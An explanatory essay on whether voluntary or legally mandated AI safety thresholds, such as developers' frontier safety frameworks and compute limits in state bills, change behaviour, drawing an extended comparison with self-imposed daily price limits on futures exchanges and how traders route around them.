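# Voluntary and Mandated Safety Thresholds in AI Development: Which Ones Change Behaviour

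## What a safety threshold is and who can set one

A safety threshold in artificial intelligence is a limit, set in advance, that obliges a developer to add protections, delay a model or stop work on it once the model reaches that limit. Companies began publishing their own thresholds in 2023, and legislators have since begun to write some of them into law. A company or an industry sets a voluntary threshold for itself and can change it without anyone's permission. A threshold is mandated if the law prescribes its value or requires compliance with it, and breaches carry a penalty. Both ideas are older than AI. Futures exchanges, where traders buy and sell goods for later delivery, have capped daily price moves for about a century, sometimes under government pressure.

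### The five parts of a threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, loosely defines a threshold as a notion of risk, set in advance, that indicates when a developer should do more to avoid an unacceptable outcome. To tell whether a threshold binds a developer, we need to know five things: what is measured, what value triggers a response, what the response is, who judges whether the model has reached that value, and what happens if the developer ignores it. A speed limit specifies all five. Drivers going faster than 50 kilometres an hour must slow down, police check their speed with a radar gun, and drivers who ignore the limit are fined. Without the police check and the fine, drivers would judge their own speed and face no penalty for ignoring the limit.

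AI thresholds mostly take one of two forms. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that the developer uses to train the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger the company tracks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. Utah's HB 286, a bill that died in the state senate in 2026, had a compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) gives the bill's terms.

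| Part | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Utah's HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the model can do to break into computer systems | Operations used to train the model |
| Trigger value | Given the right tools and access, the model finds unknown flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step | More than 10^26 |
| Response | Safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | For large developers, a public safety plan, and reports of safety incidents to a state office within 15 days |
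| Judge | OpenAI | In the first instance the developer, who holds the training records |
| Consequence | Loss of trust; a company cannot fine itself | Breach of state law, with a right for whistleblowers to sue |

The operation count is simple to work out, and two people with the same records would get nearly the same answer. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a huge body of text that the developer cuts into short pieces called tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, which is about 1.02 × 10^26 and just over the Utah threshold.

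Two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold, because they must decide how many systems count as "many" and which of them are well protected. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical capabilities. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and believed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework itself between those dates, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company built the model, set the threshold, interpreted the tests and was free to change the threshold. In this case it reached a conclusion that was inconvenient for it, so the arrangement does not prove bad faith, but an outsider who doubted the conclusion had no other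 assessment to compare it with.

The operations used to train a model are easier to count than its capabilities are to measure, but the count is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, acknowledges that more compute has so far been associated with more capable models. However, better training methods may produce a dangerous model with less compute than people expected, and a low threshold would make evaluators spend time on many large models that are harmless. The Forum therefore treats compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Ideally, a threshold would limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records of failures that engineers understand, and nobody has such records for AI. Capability thresholds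 are a compromise, because capabilities are more closely related to harm than operation counts are, and easier to measure than the probability of disaster.

### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes its capability thresholds and its response to each; "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with frameworks as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation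 of AI research. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI have thresholds but no halting conditions, and xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds.

Most of these documents rest on if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. The primer's example is a model whose advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the parameters, which would let a thief run the model and remove its restraints)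 where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Part of the attraction is political, because people can sign whether they expect such a model next year or never. Those who never expect one think the promise will require little beyond some testing.

It is hard to tell whether a model has met a threshold's condition. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model and wait to see whether they produced and released a weapon. Testers therefore set easier tasks, often questions in biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that fails these would fail the harder task too. A good score proves much less, because the model may have memorised similar questions. Some developers deal with this uncertainty by leaving a buffer. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, applies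 some protections before a model reaches its critical levels. In practice, developers measure test scores and infer the feared capability from them.

The published frameworks often leave the five parts vague or incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the current median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with fuller frameworks since then, but notes that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries,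 likewise found few explicit numerical limits on risk and no standardised external audits. Its agreement is useful because it makes no policy recommendations, whereas the Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, which may be a reason to discount the Institute's view. Microsoft makes a case for qualitative thresholds in its own framework, arguing that they are more flexible while the science is young, but that flexibility belongs to the developer and makes it hard to hold the developer to its thresholds.

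### The steps from a promise to a law

Safety thresholds range from a single company's voluntary promise to a statute, with several arrangements in between. Anthropic (2026), for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023, each of which the company could adopt on its own authority.

Under an industry agreement, competitors also watch whether a company keeps its commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges through a trade alliance in December 2024, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, offers a starting point for shared standards, which could become such an agreement if rivals adopted them.

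When a government brokers a pledge, companies make their promises to officials. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from the end of 2025 still lists six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. They faced no penalty because the pledge did not include one.

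A law can also require developers to publish their own thresholds and keep to them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to recognise a catastrophic capability.

The law sets the value of a mandated threshold. Utah's bill would have set one at 10^26, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same figure. Both bills use the number to determine which developers the rules cover. A legal threshold at which a developer must hold back a model would be much stronger, and some in the industry now ask for one. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 30 November 2026 for mandatory thresholds for companies to meet before they advance their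 models further.

An industry may adopt a voluntary rule because an official has threatened it with something worse. Chicago's wheat exchange did this in 1925 when it accepted a rule on daily price limits. The rule was voluntary by the definition above, since the exchange wrote it and could repeal it without asking anyone, but the exchange adopted it because of the official's threat rather than out of self-restraint. It helps to distinguish such a rule from the background threat, which is how likely firms think it is that government will impose a rule if they do not restrain themselves. A voluntary threshold with a strong background threat may bind as tightly as a statute while the threat lasts. Once the official leaves office or loses interest, the voluntary rule lasts only as long as the industry chooses to keep it, whereas a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it.

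California's law, by contrast, counts as mandated because the state requires developers to observe their thresholds, but each developer picks its own value. A cautious company could therefore set a stricter threshold than a careless one under the same law, and a cynical company could set one that no model will reach for years. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, restricts this choice slightly. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but the Code doesn't limit how far ahead that tier may be.

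A developer can also make some commitments that the law requires and others that it does not. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices match the Californian and European requirements. The older Preparedness Framework remains and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, which OpenAI may still be free to drop.

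The judge of a threshold can change while its value stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. This made the verdict slightly more independent of the company without changing any threshold. It is therefore worth asking who controls each of a threshold's five parts, since a single label can hide the fact that different parties control different parts.

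### Three questions about whether a threshold works

People who call a threshold effective may mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the plainest sense, a threshold changes behaviour if the developer keeps to it and carries out the specified response when the model reaches the set value. Even this can be hard to establish if the value is vague or if the developer judges whether the model has reached it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found that the companies had fulfilled some measures much better than others.

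A threshold may also be effective in the sense that the firm acts differently because of it. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. This is good evidence that they followed their thresholds, but weaker evidence that the thresholds caused the safeguards, because a company that feared a lawsuit or a scandal might have added the same ones without a framework. Establishing the cause would require knowing what the company would have done without the threshold, and researchers can usually only estimate that from similar firms or from the same firm at an earlier date.

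Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place, product or firm that the limit does not cover. If one developer turns a customer away, the customer may go to another that has no framework. A developer may train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. If a limit applies only at public release, the developer can keep using the model in-house.

One formula covers the last two questions. Let B be the amount of risky activity a firm would have undertaken without the threshold, A the amount it undertakes with it, and D the amount that reappears elsewhere because of it. The threshold reduces total risky activity by (B − A) − D. If D equals B − A, the firm has changed its conduct but the world is no safer. The result can be negative if the business goes to a rival that undertakes more risky activity than the firm gave up. The formula does not include whether the firm keeps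 its threshold, so a firm can comply perfectly without reducing risky activity overall.

In an invented example, a developer promises never to release a model that scores above 90 out of 100 on a test of laboratory planning unless staff monitor its use around the clock. The developer's best model scores 35, and it expects the next one to score 50. Its insurer already requires round-the-clock monitoring for every model the developer releases, whatever the score. Each year an auditor checks the scores and the staff rota, and truthfully reports that the developer has kept its promise. If the developer dropped the promise, it would still release the same models on the same dates with the same monitoring.

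## Why a private exchange limits its own prices

A futures exchange earns money when its customers trade, so it loses business when a rule stops them. Many exchanges nevertheless set price limits, which forbid anyone to trade a contract at more than a set amount above or below the previous day's price, even if a buyer and a seller both want to. Governments that cap petrol prices or rents impose the cap on unwilling sellers. Reiffen and Buyuksahin (2010), in *The Puzzle of Privately-imposed Price Limits*, ask why a profit-making exchange would impose a limit on itself. Some economists answer that the limit indirectly benefits the exchange or its customers, and others that officials pressed for it.

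### Futures contracts, margin and daily settlement

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a standard amount of something on a later date at a price fixed today. Evans and Mahoney study New York cotton futures in *The Effects of Price Limits on Trading Volume*. One contract covers 50,000 pounds, so at 80 cents a pound the buyer agrees to pay $40,000 on delivery. Farmers and mills use these contracts to fix their prices early, and speculators use them to bet on the price.

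Most traders close their contracts before the cotton is delivered. They gain or lose only the change in price, which they settle every day. If cotton closes a cent lower, at 79 cents, the buyer pays $500 that evening and the seller receives it. A clearing house stands between them, so neither has to worry about whether the other can pay. It takes a deposit, called margin, from each trader and keeps it if that trader fails to pay.

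The deposit is much smaller than the value of the contract. Suppose it is $1,500 and cotton falls by five cents in a day. The buyer owes $2,500. A buyer who refuses to pay loses only the $1,500, and the clearing house has to find the other $1,000 for the seller. It can sue the buyer, but lawsuits are expensive and the buyer may have nothing left. A larger deposit would solve the problem, but every trader would have to tie up more money each day to guard against a rare event.

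In September 1995 the cotton exchange limited daily price moves to two cents a pound. After a close at 80 cents, all trades the next day had to be between 78 and 82 cents. If bad news meant that cotton was really worth 75 cents, nobody would buy it at 78 and trading would stop. Someone who already held a contract to buy cotton would owe $1,000 that evening for the two-cent fall, without knowing how much further the price would drop.

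### Brennan's model of default

*A theory of price limits in futures markets* (Brennan, 1986) proposes a model in which a price limit helps the exchange by leaving traders uncertain about the size of their losses. A trader who cares only about money defaults if the loss is larger than the margin. The trader knows the exact loss when prices move freely, but when the price is stuck at its limit, the trader knows only that the loss is at least as large as the limit price implies. The trader then has to decide based on the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses. If this average is smaller than the margin, the trader pays, even on days when the true loss would have made default worthwhile.

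In a simplified example with invented numbers, daily price changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the margin is 1.6. Without a price limit, a trader who loses when the price falls defaults whenever it falls by more than 1.6, which happens on about 5.5% of days. Traders on the other side default when it rises by more than 1.6, so the clearing house faces a default on about 11% of days.

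Now the exchange sets a limit of 1. On about 15.9% of days the price would have fallen further than that, and our trader sees it stuck. The expected loss on those days is the height of the bell curve at 1, written φ(1), divided by the area under the curve beyond 1, written 1 − Φ(1):

φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 0.24197 / 0.15866 ≈ 1.525

The trader pays because the expected loss, about 1.53, is below the margin of 1.6. On roughly a third of these days the true loss is above 1.6, but the trader cannot tell which ones.

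A price limit reduces defaults only if it is tight enough. With a limit of 1.2, the expected loss is about 1.69, which is more than the margin, so the trader defaults every time the price gets stuck at the limit, twice as often as with no limit. The benefit also disappears if another market, such as an exchange abroad that trades the same good, reveals the true price. The trader then knows the loss and defaults whenever it is above 1.6.

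| Rule | What the trader knows about a large loss | Days on which this trader defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Its exact size | 5.5% |
| Limit of 1 | At least 1, and 1.53 on average | None |
| Limit of 1.2 | At least 1.2, and 1.69 on average | 11.5% |
| Limit of 1, with the true price visible elsewhere | Its exact size | 5.5% |

The exchange gains from a price limit because it can keep margin deposits low. Without a limit, it would need a margin of about 3.1, nearly twice as much, to bring this trader's defaults down to one day in a thousand. It loses business on days when the price is stuck at the limit, but trading is cheaper on all other days. The example exaggerates the lost business because its price gets stuck at the upper or lower limit on nearly a third of days. Evans and Mahoney note that some real markets can go years without such a day.

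According to Hall and Kofman (2001), the crucial assumption of Brennan's model is that there is no accurate price signal during a stoppage. The cotton market met this assumption only partly. Merchants who sold physical cotton usually quoted prices in cents above or below the futures price, so when futures hit their price limit, the merchants lost their reference price and much of their trade stopped too. But options on cotton futures (rights to buy or sell a futures contract at a fixed price) had no limit, and traders dealt in them in the pit next door.

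*Risk aversion and price limits in futures markets* (Chou, Lin and Yu, 2005) shows that the model also needs a trader who doesn't much mind risk. In the example, defaulting costs 1.6, while paying costs 1.53 on average but might cost 3. A cautious trader could reasonably prefer the certain loss from defaulting. The earlier *Price limits, margin requirements, and default risk* (Chou, Lin and Yu, 2000) added a second day to the model, because the part of the fall that the limit blocks arrives the next morning. If traders had no outside information, limits could still eliminate default and reduce the margin, but the interruptions to trading were costly and the contract became more expensive overall.

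A limit also delays payment. In the example, the losing trader pays 1 in the evening and on average still owes the winner about 0.53. Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, describes this delay as an interest-free loan from winners to losers, and argues that it may threaten the clearing house's guarantee. On Friday 13 October 1989, futures on the S&P 500 share index stopped at a limit, and on Monday they opened five points lower. Moser values the weekend's loan at $58.6 million, but this seems to be a slip, because 117,202 contracts at $500 a point give $58.6 million for one point and about $293 million for five. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts traded, had book equity of $79.3 million at the end of 1988. It also held the traders' margin, so it wasn't necessarily close to failure, but in this respect the limit added to the risk that Brennan's limit is meant to reduce.

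If exchanges use limits as a substitute for deposits, contracts with limits should have lower margins. Chen (2002), in *Price Limits and Margin Requirements in Futures Markets*, found that they do, and questioned calls to abolish limits. The finding is consistent with Brennan's model but doesn't confirm it, because exchanges choose both the limit and the margin, and something else about a contract could explain both. Chen also attributes the benefit to a different cause, the costs traders face in adjusting their portfolios. *Optimal clearing margin, capital and price limits for futures clearinghouses* models how much protection a clearing house should hold. For the Winnipeg Commodity Exchange, the model gives a substantially lower total of margin and capital with price limits than without them. The savings can therefore be large, but the model doesn't show whether any exchange adopted limits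 to obtain them.

### Cooling off, forced selling and insurance

Exchanges usually say that limits calm the market. They argue that speculators sometimes overreact and push the price away from what the good is worth, and that a pause gives better-informed traders time to push it back. If so, prices should tend to reverse after a day at the limit. If large moves instead reflect real news, such as a failed harvest, the limit only postpones them and the price should keep going in the same direction. Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst (2019), in *On commodity price limits*, find that prices mostly kept going in the same direction in 12 commodity markets, which counts against overreaction as the usual cause of large moves.

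A pause might help even when nobody has overreacted. Reiffen and Buyuksahin summarise an argument by Chowdhry and Nanda (1998) that a large fall in price can exhaust the credit of investors who trade with borrowed money and force them to sell. Their sales push the price down further and may force others to sell too. A price limit could interrupt this spiral.

Kodres and O'Brien (1994) treat price limits as insurance. Some traders already hold risky positions and cannot buy protection against every price movement. A limit restricts how far the price can move against them in a day, and in return they give up some of the gain when it moves in their favour. Traders who don't yet know which side they will be on may all prefer a market with this rule, in which case an exchange could attract customers by offering it.

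These explanations, like Brennan's, assume that the limit prevents trading at extreme prices. If traders can take the same position in options, they can still overreact there, and they can still see from the options price how much they have lost. Reiffen and Buyuksahin call the exchange's policy a puzzle because the livestock contracts they studied had options without limits.

### Official pressure and the Chicago rule of 1925

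Moser argues that exchanges adopted price limits only when governments threatened to regulate them. In February 1917 Germany announced that its submarines would sink ships in the main Atlantic lanes, and cotton fell by more than five cents a pound. The price later rose to a record high after Congress subsidised insurance for shipping. That August the New York Cotton Exchange introduced the first American price limit, three cents a day. Moser dates it to 22 August and reports that the government had requested it. Janardanan and colleagues give 27 August and quote the exchange's stated aim of avoiding "abnormal fluctuations of price created by the European war". Moser found no record of the price ever reaching the limit.

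Chicago had a similar experience with oats. The government froze the price of wheat during the war, which unsettled the prices of other grains and drew the attention of the federal Food Administration. The Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange, responded by limiting daily moves in the price of oats to two cents. It removed the limit after the war, once wheat futures were trading again.

The 1925 rule followed a sharp rise and fall in wheat prices. Saleuddin (2017), in *The United States Federal Government and the Making of Modern Futures Markets*, reconstructs these events from the archives of the exchange and its regulator. Wheat for delivery in May 1925 rose from $1.20 a bushel in July 1924 to $2.06 at the end of January, then fell to about $1.35 in early April. Many people blamed Arthur Cutten, a speculator who had bought heavily, although later research attributes the swings to supply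 and demand. Most farmers had sold too early to benefit from the high prices, and millers complained that they could no longer hedge.

Under the Grain Futures Act of 1922, only exchanges that the government had designated as "contract markets" could trade grain futures, so an exchange that lost its designation would lose that business. On 31 March 1925 William Jardine, the new Secretary of Agriculture, wrote to a senator that revoking the designation was the apparent remedy if investigators proved manipulation. He also called it "an exceedingly serious step" that would require absolute proof. According to the official history by the CFTC, today's futures regulator, the law gave the decision to a commission of three cabinet members, so Jardine could not make it alone. In May, according to the Hawera Star's *Wheat Market* (1925), he alleged manipulation, admitted that he did not yet have the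 evidence for convictions, and said he wanted a way to prevent such erratic prices. Time reported that on a visit to the exchange he said that when a price swung 15 cents in one day "there is undoubtedly gambling going on".

Reiffen and Buyuksahin report that Jardine threatened to revoke the designation unless the exchange made several changes, including letting its directors limit daily price moves. The exchange complied. According to Moser, the directors could restrict prices to within 5% of the previous day's average closing price after giving ten hours' notice. They also decided what counted as an emergency. The rule was fairly weak because the notice period kept it from stopping a crash already under way. With wheat at $1.50 a bushel, a limit of 5% in either direction would also still have allowed the 15-cent spread that Jardine had complained about.

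*Lessons from Another Crisis* (Saleuddin, 2015) shows that the exchange's leaders had good connections in Washington and sometimes asked officials to threaten it. The leaders wanted a modern clearing house, which their members had repeatedly rejected. In July 1925 the exchange's president wanted Jardine to "order" one, and in August Jardine threatened legislation. The threat was probably empty, because Congress had little interest in passing a new law. We don't know whether the leaders also invited the pressure for price limits, but they clearly found an outside threat useful against their own members.

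Price limits became permanent ten years later, again under pressure. In March 1934 President Roosevelt signed a code for the grain exchanges that set maximum price limits and allowed each exchange to choose stricter ones. The Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for such codes in May 1935, and Congress began considering a law that would restore their provisions. To prevent such a law, the Chicago exchange wrote permanent limits into all its contracts. The law Congress passed in 1936 only let officials review contract terms, so the exchange kept control of its limits.

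### Who bears the harm

Official pressure explains why exchanges adopted limits better than it explains why some lasted. The limit on oats disappeared soon after the war. In the 1980s exchanges dropped limits on currency futures, and on share-index futures when New York's stock traders objected, though the share-index limits returned after the crash of 1987. Limits on many farm goods stayed in place for decades. Brennan's model suggests one reason. Banks trade currencies with one another all day, so traders can still see roughly what a currency is worth when its futures hit a limit, but merchants rely on the futures market for the price of cotton.

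A self-imposed limit tends to last when the firm bears the harm that the limit prevents. If a trader defaults, the clearing house has to pay the winner, and the exchange and its members stand to lose money. Before Chicago had a modern clearing house, the losses fell directly on members, and more than 42% of them lost money when one trader, George Phillips, went bankrupt in 1902. Moser (1992) describes a similar view of margin, in which exchanges raise deposits in volatile times because their own risk has grown. No official has to watch an exchange that is protecting its own money. Volatile prices are different, because much of the harm falls on farmers and millers, while the exchange may earn more from the extra trading. The exchange therefore has reason to drop a limit that only protects outsiders when they stop complaining.

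For an organisation to restrain itself, the harm must fall on the people who control its decisions as well as on the organisation as a whole. Chicago's lack of a modern clearing house exposed its exchange members to one another's defaults and drove hedging business to rival exchanges. But the largest and richest members benefited, because everyone preferred to trade with firms that were unlikely to fail, and powerful members blocked the introduction of a modern clearing house for years.

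This explanation fits livestock futures less well. They had price limits from their launch in the 1960s, and the limits remained after unrestricted options arrived in the 1980s, even though those options should have removed much of the limits' protection against default. Reiffen and Buyuksahin suggest that the limits may still do some good by making trading more expensive, or that the exchange may be responding to indirect official pressure. An exchange is more likely to keep a limit that serves its own interests, but it can also keep one after the original reason for it has gone.

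AI developers bear only some of the harms that their thresholds address. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a valuable product, so it has its own reasons to keep a threshold that triggers stronger security. If somebody uses its model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be strangers, and the developer will be harmed only through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. We should therefore expect a developer under pressure from rivals to relax its threshold for weapons misuse before the one that protects its weights.

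## How price limits change traders' behaviour

An exchange can forbid trades beyond a certain price, but the traders who wanted to make them still have cotton to sell or losses to cover. They can wait until the next day or take an equivalent position in another contract. If they expect the price to reach the limit, they can also trade before it does. How much a price limit achieves depends largely on which of these they do.

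### What happens the next morning

Reiffen and Buyuksahin examined futures on pork bellies, lean hogs and live cattle at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange between January 1998 and February 2005. The limits were tight: live cattle could at first move by only $1.50 per hundred pounds in a day, about 2% of the average price. Contracts closed at a limit 1,049 times. Leaving out days with no change, the price opened further in the same direction the next morning after 75 to 79% of these closes. If the limits had stopped traders from overreacting, the price should have turned back.

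The count leaves out days when the price touched the limit but retreated before the close. A pause is most likely to have calmed the market on those days, so the share of reversals among all hits may be higher. The 1,049 hits also represent fewer separate events, because news that moves the price of cattle for June delivery usually moves the August price too. On an average limit day, three or more delivery months closed at their limits. But prices still continued in the same direction 77 to 82% of the time when only the delivery month with the most open contracts was counted.

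Large price moves might continue the next day even without limits. To separate out the effect of limits, Kim and Rhee (1997) compared Tokyo stocks that hit their limits with stocks that almost did, for example by moving 90% of the permitted distance. According to Reiffen and Buyuksahin's summary, prices were significantly more likely to keep moving in the same direction after a hit than after a near miss. Janardanan and colleagues made the same comparison for nine commodities between 1991 and 2016 in an earlier draft of their paper on commodity limits. On average, prices rose another 0.62% the day after a contract hit its upper limit and fell another 0.63% the day after it hit its lower one, but they barely moved after near misses. The limits had therefore delayed part of a price change that was going to happen anyway.

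The delay can last much longer than a night. In October 2003 one live cattle contract closed at its upper limit on seven trading days in a row. Beef was scarce because many countries had banned Canadian beef over mad cow disease and American suppliers were making up the shortfall. The price limit could not increase the supply of beef.

Limits did not drive speculators away either. Janardanan and colleagues used official reports on traders' positions and found that speculators bought more after the price hit an upper limit and sold more after it hit a lower one. They behaved much the same when the price came close to a limit without reaching it.

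### How options reveal the blocked price

On a limit day the futures market no longer shows what a good is worth, but traders can work it out from option prices. A call is an option to buy a futures contract at a fixed price (the strike price), and a put is an option to sell one at that price. Put-call parity relates the prices of the two options to the price of the futures contract.

In an example with invented prices, live cattle futures closed yesterday at $73.00 and are now stuck at the upper limit of $74.50. A trader who wants to buy cannot find a seller. The trader can instead buy a call with a strike price of $74 for $2.60 and sell a put with the same strike price and expiry date for $1.10, paying $1.50 overall. If cattle are worth more than $74 when the options expire, the trader uses the call to buy at $74. If they are worth less, the owner of the put makes the trader buy at $74.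 Either way, the trader buys at $74 and has already paid $1.50, so the effective price is $75.50, a dollar above the limit.

The exact formula adds interest on the $1.50:

F = X + (C − P)e^(r(T − t))

F is the futures price that the options imply, X the strike price, C and P the prices of the call and the put, r the interest rate and T − t the time to expiry in years. With interest at 5% and a tenth of a year left, F is about $75.51. The formula strictly applies only to options that owners cannot exercise before expiry, and owners of the Chicago options could exercise theirs early. Even so, on ordinary days the implied price of live cattle differed from the actual futures price by less than a cent on average.

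Reiffen and Buyuksahin then tested whether the gap between the implied price and the limit price predicted the next morning's opening price. Each dollar of gap was associated with a further move of 50 cents to a dollar.

| Contract | Closes at the limit | Price went on in the same direction | Further move for each $1 of gap | Extra options trading on limit days, in futures equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
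| Pork bellies | 488 | 79% | $0.98 | 6.5, against an average of 4.3 |
| Lean hogs | 295 | 75% | $0.60 | 59, against an average of 49 |
| Live cattle | 266 | 77% | $0.52 | 157, against an average of 160 |

Live cattle prices also tended to move about 21 cents further even when the options showed no gap. So in the example, we would expect futures to open about 73 cents above the limit, at roughly $75.23.

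The forecasts were useful, but the gap explained only 17 to 27% of the variation in the next morning's move. News arrives overnight, and options prices can be wrong when most traders want to be on the same side of a trade. Janardanan and colleagues found a similar relationship in their nine markets, where a 1% gap predicted a 0.76% move at the next opening. They suggest that options dealers can take on only limited risk, so a rush of buyers pushes the implied price too high.

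This imprecision matters for the theory that limits prevent default by hiding traders' losses. Chou, Lin and Yu (2005) simulated a market in which the gap and the next morning's move had a correlation of 0.75, and limits still cut deliberate defaults by more than half. The correlation in the livestock markets was weaker, at 0.39 to 0.52, so the limits may have kept some of their value to the clearing house even though options trading was unrestricted.

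### Where the trading goes

Trading in livestock options roughly doubled on limit days, but from a low base. For live cattle, the limit reduced futures trading by about 1,136 contracts per delivery month, or 40%, while options trading rose by the equivalent of 157. The extra options trading therefore offset about a seventh of the reduction, leaving a net fall of about 979 contracts on the day. Some of those trades presumably took place when the market reopened, which the calculation ignores. The evidence is weaker for hogs and pork bellies. The fall in hog futures trading was too small to distinguish from chance, and the fall in pork belly futures trading disappeared under a different measure of price changes.

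When cotton futures hit their price limit, all the lost trading appeared to move to options. Evans and Mahoney studied the 20 trading days of September 1995, when the futures price hit its limit on more than half the days. They estimated that futures trading fell from 7,671 contracts on a day without a limit hit to 2,557 on a day spent entirely at the limit, while options trading rose from 4,784 contracts to 14,056. An option's price usually moves less than the futures price, so they converted the options into futures equivalents before adding the two markets together. The total fell from 10,064 to 9,587, which is not a significant change. With so few days, however, the margin of error includes a fall of around 40%, so the study doesn't prove that all the trading moved.

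*The Effects of Daily Price Limits on Cotton Futures and Options Trading* (Evans and Mahoney, 1996) shows how traders moved from futures to options when futures hit their price limit. On 11 September, the Department of Agriculture cut its forecast of the American cotton crop by 1.5 million bales. By the next day, options implied a price for October cotton eight cents above the previous close, but futures could rise by only two cents. Traders therefore combined calls and puts to imitate futures. An average of 93 brokers handled trades in these combinations on three days when futures hit the limit, compared with 50 on three days when they did not.

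Some traders kept trading futures at the limit price, even when the options market showed a much better one, because their firms barred them from using options. The exchange's limit constrained these traders most, since they were already under stricter rules.

The result for coffee was different. *Migration of price discovery in semiregulated derivatives markets* (Hall, Kofman and Manaster, 2006) examined New York coffee futures that had limits alongside options that had none. According to Reiffen and Buyuksahin, the study found no significant shift to options, but trading rose in the coffee contract closest to delivery, which had no limit. Coffee keeps well, so a contract for delivery next month is a reasonable substitute for one several months later. This is less true of cattle, which keep growing and eventually become too old to deliver, and whose prices for different months sometimes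 move in opposite directions. The coffee study also used data on the number of trades but not the number of contracts in each, so it could have missed some movement into options.

Cotton also stores well, but its traders still chose options. Most cotton delivery months had limits and tended to hit them together, which left few futures to move to. On 13 September 1995, the December 1995 contract was stuck at its limit, and its volume fell by about 6,500 contracts. The December 1996 contract could still trade freely, but its volume rose by only about 550. These results are consistent with traders moving to whichever unrestricted contract most closely matches the one they wanted.

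That contract may be in another country. Futures on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index trade in both Osaka and Singapore. According to Reiffen and Buyuksahin, *The influence of daily price limits on trading in Nikkei futures* (Berkman and Steenbeek, 1998) found that trading moved to Singapore when the Osaka price hit its daily limit. Osaka also used to halt trading if the next trade would differ from the last by more than 30 yen, a threshold it raised to 60 yen in February 1994. *Intraday trading halts in the Nikkei futures market* (Martens and Steenbeek, 2001) concluded that these halts generally failed to reduce volatility or prevent price jumps, at least partly because Osaka's traders could use Singapore. *Race to the Center* (1996), an International Monetary Fund paper, found that some business also moved from one exchange to the other when either demanded larger deposits from traders.

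An exchange can stop traders from avoiding a limit by switching to some of its other contracts. Under Osaka Exchange's *Static Circuit Breaker Rules* (2025), when orders for the main futures contract on an index reach the limit, the exchange normally halts all its futures on that index, including smaller versions, for at least ten minutes. To stop traders from switching to contracts listed elsewhere, it needs other exchanges to act. CME Group, owner of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, changed the limits and halts on its Nikkei futures to bring them closer to Osaka's. SGX (2011), Singapore's exchange, already had a 2,000-point limit on its Nikkei futures when it announced additional, narrower limits from 16 March 2011, days after Japan's earthquake and tsunami. These would apply only if the contract had settled below 10,000 points. Evans and Mahoney argue that such coordination is essential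 if a limit is meant to reduce trading.

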